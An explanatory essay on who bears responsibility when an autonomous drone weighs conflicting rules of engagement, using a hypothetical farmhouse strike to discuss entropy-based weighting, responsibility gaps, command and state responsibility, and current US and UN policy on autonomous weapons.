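The ranking switches at a force-protection weight of 6/13, or about 0.46, so the expert's involvement reverses it. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement matters. But the formula gives an attribute more weight the further the simulations depart from what the expert expected, regardless of how important the expert thinks it is. The expert expected shares of 0.10 and 0.90 for proportionality, and the simulations produced 0.20 and 0.80. If the expert had predicted the simulated shares exactly, proportionality would have received a weight of zero. The remaining variant is uninformative here because it always gives equal weights when there are only two attributes.

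The main objection to the approach is that an attribute's variation does not measure its moral importance. Akay and colleagues cite a version of this objection by Chen, who argued that entropy weights do not necessarily reflect how much an attribute matters. If one plan kills 200 civilians in every simulation and another kills 10 in every simulation, deaths do not vary within either plan, so on the paper's reasoning they carry little information and deserve little weight, although they are the most important difference between the plans.

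Akay and colleagues reply that older methods took their weights from differences between the options, while theirs looks at how each option's results vary across situations. They argue that an attribute that changes with circumstances gives information about those circumstances. They concede that this is still different from the kind of importance people have in mind. On their account, moral importance enters earlier, when a decision-maker approves each measure as an acceptable proxy and approves its range, which should reflect how much that ethical dimension matters.

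The entropy formula also contradicts the paper's own premise that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is similar for every option. Entropy is highest when the variances are equal, and force protection received the larger weight because its variance was more evenly divided. The usual correction is to subtract each entropy from its maximum possible value before calculating the weights. This would change the weights to about 0.38 and 0.62 and put scenario 2 ahead, by 9.2 to 8.2.

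The attributes also raise legal problems. Geiss, in *The Principle of Proportionality*, describes considerable controversy over how far a force may count the safety of its own troops as military advantage. Proportionality in law also already compares harm with advantage, so scoring advantage separately may count it twice.

Changing the units of an attribute changes the scores but not the attribute's entropy weight, because the shares of variance stay the same. The method requires utilities between 0 and 1, but the averages in the example go up to 15. If force protection runs from 0 to 20 and proportionality from 0 to 10, converting both to the required scale gives scenario 1 a score of 0.59 and scenario 2 a score of 0.68, which reverses the published ranking. If both run from 0 to 20, scenario 1 stays ahead. The person who approves those ranges therefore sets the rate of exchange between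 military advantage and civilian harm, and it would be better to ask that person for the rate directly.

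## Who answers for the trade-off

When a navy or air force asks someone how much weight to give civilian harm relative to military advantage, it also learns who can defend that weighting afterwards. But the weighting is only one of several contributions to a decision, and each contributor can blame the others.

### One strike and the people behind it

Suppose an armed drone, patrolling at night with its radio jammed, finds a rocket launcher preparing to fire on a camp where friendly soldiers are asleep. A standing order requires the drone to defend the camp. A rule of engagement, stricter than the law, requires it to hold fire if a nearby building may be occupied, and a farmhouse stands beside the launcher. The drone cannot obey both, so its software weighs them.

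The software estimates a 10% chance that the house is occupied, and that a strike would then kill eight civilians, for an expected 0.8 civilian deaths. Holding fire would lead to four soldiers' deaths on average, and each civilian death counts three times as much as a soldier's.

- Firing: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4
- Holding fire: 4

The drone destroys the launcher and kills a family of eight.

The drone would have held fire if the weight on a civilian death had been above 5, or if the estimated chance that the house was occupied had been above one in six. That estimate was far too low because analysts had based it on daytime images, taken while families were out in the fields. At night about 60% of the houses in the area are occupied, and with that figure the expected loss from firing would have been 14.4.

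| Who | What they contributed | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and lawyers who wrote the rules | The order to defend the camp and the rule about buildings | An enemy might park a launcher beside a house |
| Staff who set the weight | The factor of 3 | At which odds that factor would permit a strike |
| Analysts who supplied the probability | The figure of 10% | All their images came from daytime flights |
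| Officials who approved the system | Permission to use it | Whether the tests included night missions |
| The commander who ordered the patrol | The time, place and mission | The drone would fly at night and might lose its radio |

The analysts knew that their images showed the area by day, and the commander knew that the drone would fly by night. Neither fact is alarming on its own, and nobody had put the two together. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It makes blame hard to assign, but an investigator could still find fault, most likely with the officials who approved the system, because it was their job to check that the parts fitted together.

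### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, a problem he called the *responsibility gap*. We normally blame a machine's maker or user because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning in use may act in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that the maker and user then lack the control that blame requires, and that the machine itself can't properly be blamed either.

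Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), by eliminating the candidates for blame:

- *The programmers.* They may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the purpose of autonomy is to let it make choices that they did not make for it.
- *The commander.* If the weapon selects its own targets for reasons that the commander cannot control, it is unfair to blame him for the selection.
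- *The machine.* Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and a machine cannot.

Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but are too immature to bear the responsibility themselves.

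This argument fits the farmhouse strike poorly. Anyone with the drone's inputs could have calculated the figures of 2.4 and 4 before takeoff, so its makers could have predicted what the software did. The argument is stronger when a neural network has learned its priorities from examples and nobody can state the weight it gives to a civilian death.

A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do usually knows that, and can be responsible for taking the risk. Someone who releases a tiger in a town is responsible for the person it bites, even though he could not have predicted who it would be. But this reasoning applies only if taking the risk was unreasonable. If the weapon had made fewer mistakes than soldiers in thousands of realistic tests, then failed in a way that nobody had seen before, the decision to use it may have been reasonable and there may be no one to blame. Other weapons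 also cause accidents that are no one's fault, so this possibility is not a decisive objection to autonomous weapons. It would become a more serious objection if armed forces let learning machines make many decisions that people now make, because a larger share of deaths would then be no one's fault.

### Commanders and states

A common reply to the gap is that commanders already answer for what their forces do. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. The prosecution must show that he knew or should have known about the crimes, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished.

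This doctrine, known as *command responsibility*, applies awkwardly to machines because it presupposes a crime by a subordinate. A drone has no guilty mind, so it cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor could instead treat the drone as a weapon and the strike as the commander's own act. But the "should have known" standard is for crimes by subordinates. If the attack is the commander's own, the prosecutor would generally have to prove what the commander actually intended or knew, which is harder. Legislators could close this gap with a new law that treats a machine's unlawful strike as if a soldier had carried it out.

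State responsibility avoids the problem of the guilty mind, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and a court does not usually have to find any individual guilty first. The farmhouse strike is therefore the state's act, however many people contributed to it. Additional Protocol I, which contains the proportionality rule, also makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

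There still has to be a violation, and if 10% was a reasonable estimate on the information available, the strike may have been proportionate even though it killed eight people. A lawyer for the family might do better to invoke the duty to take precautions and ask why the drone did not check the house for body heat before it fired. The family would also struggle to bring the claim, because governments normally bring such claims against each other, and state immunity often blocks private lawsuits in foreign courts.

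According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the United Nations holds that states and the people who decide to use autonomous weapons remain responsible under international law, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. An investigator therefore cannot blame the drone, but this principle does not help them choose between the analysts and the commander.

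### Intent, recklessness and a tidy calculation

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. In the farmhouse case, the commander who launched the drone knew nothing about the house, and the staff knew the weight but not where the drone would go. Each defendant can point to the drone's log, which seems to show a careful decision, with 0.8 expected civilian deaths set against four soldiers' lives and a weight that favoured civilians.

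The averages also make the risk look milder than it was. The strike would kill either nobody or eight people, but its expected toll of 0.8 looks like less than one death. Someone who approved a table of averages may never have considered that eight people could die.

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Courts have differed on whether it is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court has generally read its statute as requiring more. Even where recklessness is enough, a prosecutor in the farmhouse case would need evidence that someone knew the 10% came from daytime images and used it for a night patrol anyway. Mere carelessness about where the figure came from would be negligence,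 which is seldom a war crime.

People can also adjust a calculation to give the answer they want. Suppose the staff first set the weight at 6, found in exercises that the drones held fire too often for the commander's liking, and lowered the weight until the drones fired. The log of the strike would show only the final weight, 3. The earlier weights and the messages explaining each change would be much better evidence of what the staff intended.

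If investigators have those records, software can be easier to investigate than a soldier. They can rerun the software's decision with the correct probability, but a soldier's memory of how likely he thought the house was to be empty may change once he learns who was inside.

### What to record, and whom to bind

Arkin's design for the ethical governor includes a *responsibility advisor* to establish who has agreed to answer for a mission. Before the mission, it informs the operator and commander of their responsibilities and requires them to accept these explicitly. It also informs them of changes to the constraints on the weapon. An operator who wants to override a refusal by the governor must also accept responsibility for the override.

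This makes it difficult for anyone to claim they did not know they were in charge. But it records acceptance, which is easier to obtain than understanding. In the farmhouse case, the record would name the commander but not the analysts. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. A signature on a screen could put the commander in that position.

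In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders do more of their thinking before a system is deployed. They would use an *advance control directive* to authorise what it may do. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which people set out what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders prepare the directive by working with the system during development and in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulations slow down a system that acts too fast for people to follow and speed up one that acts too slowly to hold their attention. Commanders could then examine a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds one decision at a time, and might review a submarine drone's months of surveillance in an afternoon.

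Devitt treats the directive as an explicit contract that lawyers can examine after an incident. She says moral responsibility depends on a person's freedom to decide, their knowledge and ability, and whether they could reasonably foresee the consequences. The planning is meant to help commanders meet these conditions. She does not draft the legal terms, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for the idea to work.

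The medical comparison is imperfect because a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's concerns what may happen to other people, such as the family in the farmhouse, who never agreed to it. An advance control directive can therefore help to show who is responsible, but it cannot supply the consent that makes a medical directive so persuasive. Patients' directives also become hard to apply in circumstances the patient didn't foresee, and rule conflicts are often unforeseen.

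In Akay and colleagues' method, people make choices before and after a simulation, and a named person makes the final decision, provided there is time. If a weapon ran the simulations and decided for itself, no named person would make that decision.

Under *imputed accountability*, the law designates in advance a person or body to answer for a machine's acts, whether or not they were at fault. Employers already answer for many of their employees' mistakes on this basis. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a similar rule in *War Torts* (2016), under which states would pay for serious harm done by autonomous weapons. Imputed accountability works well for compensation but is a bad basis for prison sentences, because it is unjust to punish a commander for something he could not have prevented.

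| Proposal | What it records | Whom it binds | Effect in the farmhouse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility advisor | Acceptance of responsibility before the mission and at any override | Operator and commander | Names the commander but not the analysts |
| Advance control directive | The limits on the system and the planning behind them | Commanders who authorise it | Could expose the false 10%, if someone simulates a night patrol |
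| Choice before and after simulation | The approved measures, the options and the final choice | Those who approve the measures, and the commander | Helps only if the commander chooses a policy before take-off |
| Imputed accountability | The harm and whose weapon caused it | A designated body, usually the state | Pays the surviving relatives without proof of fault |

None of the four, as described, requires anyone to record where each probability came from. A note on the 10% recording who estimated it, from which images and for what hours would have let software flag the mismatch before take-off. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 places a roughly similar duty on programmers who use AI tools. It makes them fully accountable for code written with AI and requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules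 for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance covers how people write and test software, but a similar record for weights and probabilities would have been more useful to the family's lawyers.

### Whether approving weights means approving decisions

Approving a weight does not mean approving every decision it helps to produce. When the staff approved a weight of 3, they approved a general condition that the drone may fire whenever three times the expected civilian deaths is less than the expected deaths among soldiers. They did not know about the farmhouse or approve the 10% probability, and with the right probability the same weight would have saved the family.

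But the staff still bear some responsibility for the strikes. Suppose a fleet of drones carries out 500 strikes a year, each with an expected toll of 0.8 civilian deaths. If the estimates are right, the staff can foresee about 400 deaths a year, though not who will die. They are responsible for accepting that total, much as a government is responsible for the foreseeable effects of raising a speed limit.

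They may also have approved actions that they would reject if asked about them directly. A weight of 3 permits a strike expected to kill 100 civilians if it saves 301 soldiers. An officer who accepted that weight while thinking about a single farmhouse might refuse the strike, either because his objection to civilian deaths grows faster than their number or because he never considered such a case. His approval of the weight is therefore poor evidence that he agrees with the strike.

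A navy or air force could test this before deployment. It could show the staff 200 simulated strikes that the weight permits, including several close to the switch point and several with very high stakes, and ask them to judge each one without seeing the software's choice. If they would refuse 40 of them, the weight does not represent their judgement, and they could change the weight or limit its use, for example to strikes with fewer than two expected civilian deaths. If they accept nearly all of them, approving the weight comes much closer to approving the decisions themselves, at least in cases like the ones they saw.

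The proportionality experiments suggest that another group of officers might refuse a different 40. The test can show that particular people endorse a weight, which accountability requires, but not that the weight is right.

### What remains after a justified breach

Suppose now that the 10% estimate was accurate and the house was occupied only through bad luck. Most people would still think the family's relatives are owed something. The British philosopher Bernard Williams explained why in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). Like Ross, he thought that an overridden duty still requires something of us, whereas we simply drop a belief that turns out to be false. Philosophers now call what remains, including regret, *moral residue* or a *moral remainder*.

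Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a bystander doesn't feel. We would think less of him if he shrugged it off, even though we would tell him he was not to blame. Philosophers who reject genuine dilemmas reply that regret does not prove that the driver, or anyone else, broke a binding duty. The practical consequences are much the same on either view, because the person who caused the harm still has reason to go to the child's parents.

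Software that resolves a conflict by comparing 2.4 with 4 has nothing like this regret. Once it has found the lower number, the rule about occupied buildings has no further effect. Some philosophers think certain choices ought to be difficult, and that recognising what is lost is part of acting responsibly. A designer can't program that recognition, but can make the software keep the information people will need to act on it.

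The relatives should first get an explanation. They can reasonably ask which rule the system overrode, what the force hoped to gain and who approved that trade-off. "The algorithm calculated the optimal action" answers none of these questions. Parts of the answer may have to stay secret in wartime, but that is a weak reason to withhold the fact that a drone fired on the house despite information that it might be occupied.

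An inquiry is worth holding even when nobody seems to be at fault, because without one, a force cannot tell whether an estimate was sound or just lucky. In the original version of the case, an inquiry would have uncovered the daytime images. Investigators should look for other strikes that used the same figure, and the drones should stop using it in the meantime.

Redress is legally the most difficult of the three. The law of armed conflict imposes no general duty to compensate the victims of a lawful strike. Armed forces, including those of the United States, have sometimes made voluntary payments to bereaved families without admitting liability. These payments tend to depend on a commander's discretion and on the family's ability to reach someone who can authorise them. A state that decides in advance how many civilian deaths it will accept could also set aside money then to pay the families.

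A utility function might add 0.5 to the expected loss of an action that breaks the rule about buildings. This penalty affects how the software ranks the action, but it gives the victims' relatives nothing. A designer may still be tempted to think that it settles what they are owed.

### When less harm means less justice

Autonomous weapons may reduce civilian deaths and still leave more victims without justice. Suppose soldiers on a certain kind of mission kill 20 civilians a year, 10 of them through recklessness or neglect that a court could establish. Drones on the same missions would kill 12, all through errors that were nobody's fault. Using drones would save eight lives a year, but no family would have anyone to hold to account, while 10 families a year would if soldiers carried out the missions.

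The philosophical argument behind this example starts from the right not to be killed, which people keep unless they do something to lose it. Violating a right normally means breaching a duty, but a machine has no duties, since it cannot understand or care about them. If none of the people behind the machine breached a duty either, the family's death begins to look like a lightning strike, for which nobody owes an apology or compensation. That is hard to accept, because the state chose to send the drone.

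One could resist the conclusion in several ways, but each has a problem. One could say that a machine can violate rights even though it has no duties, but then it is unclear why a falling boulder cannot. One could program the drone to behave as though it had duties, which might reduce the number of deaths but would not make anyone answerable to the family. Or one could hold the people who built and used the drone responsible for every death, which is often right but is harder to defend when all of them took proper care.

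The argument is that reducing harm can conflict with putting things right for those harmed, so armed forces that reduce harm are not excused from putting things right. It does not follow that they should accept more deaths in order to have more people to punish. Any villager who did not know what the year would bring would surely prefer 12 deaths to 20, but the same villager, if bereaved, might have wanted a trial that the drones had made impossible.

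Compensation without proof of fault removes much of this conflict. The state benefits from using drones, so it is fair to ask it to compensate the people harmed by their use. Money cannot provide a wrongdoer's admission or punishment, but this matters only when someone did wrong. The difficult cases are those in which someone was at fault but the division of work has hidden it, as with the daytime images. In those cases, better records help hold them responsible without causing any deaths.

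### American policy

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. Designers must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. American officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the policy does not require a person to control each shot. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

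The directive does not appear to contain any method for resolving conflicts among those rules. Under the nearest provision, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits that commanders and operators intended must break it off or get further instructions from an operator. The drone with a jammed radio would therefore have to hold fire, and the launcher would then shell the camp.

The 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" to include unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, rules of engagement and commander's intent allow, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the commander's intent includes a weight of 3, someone could argue that the farmhouse strike was within that intent and was not a failure.

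Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of waivers. This lets Congress find out who allowed a weapon to skip the review, but not how the weapon ranks or weighs its rules.

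In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable systems that respect the chain of command. Its accountability passage makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It has no provision on conflicts between rules or on who should set the weights in a targeting decision.

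How the Pentagon defines a weapon system may matter more than either text. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the reviews could cover the software that weighed the possible actions as well as the aircraft that carried the missile.

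Other American documents take mixed positions on human control. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

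American allies use slightly different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal site, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. These phrases concern how closely people are involved, so the drone's designers could not have used them to decide which rule should give way.

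### The Red Cross and the Geneva negotiations

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the committee repeated this position in November 2026. The committee also wants people to be able to supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time. Its position doesn't include a method for resolving conflicts between rules, though it would make some of them rarer. A ban on unpredictable weapons might cover a neural network whose priorities nobody can state. The drone that struck the farmhouse was predictable and aimed at a launcher, so neither ban would clearly cover it. Much would depend on the treaty's restrictions on weapons it doesn't ban.

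States negotiate on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the report sets out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as the basis for negotiations, but leaves the instrument's legal form open. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations wanted states to agree to negotiate a protocol within a year.

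At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, states agreed only that the experts would spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross committee regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed negotiations the month before. In the meantime, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

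Public accounts of the experts' report and of the conference mention no provision on conflicts between a weapon's rules, but the new mandate would allow one. States that cannot agree on which rule should prevail, or on how much a civilian life should count against a soldier's, might still agree that each must record who made those choices for its own weapons.
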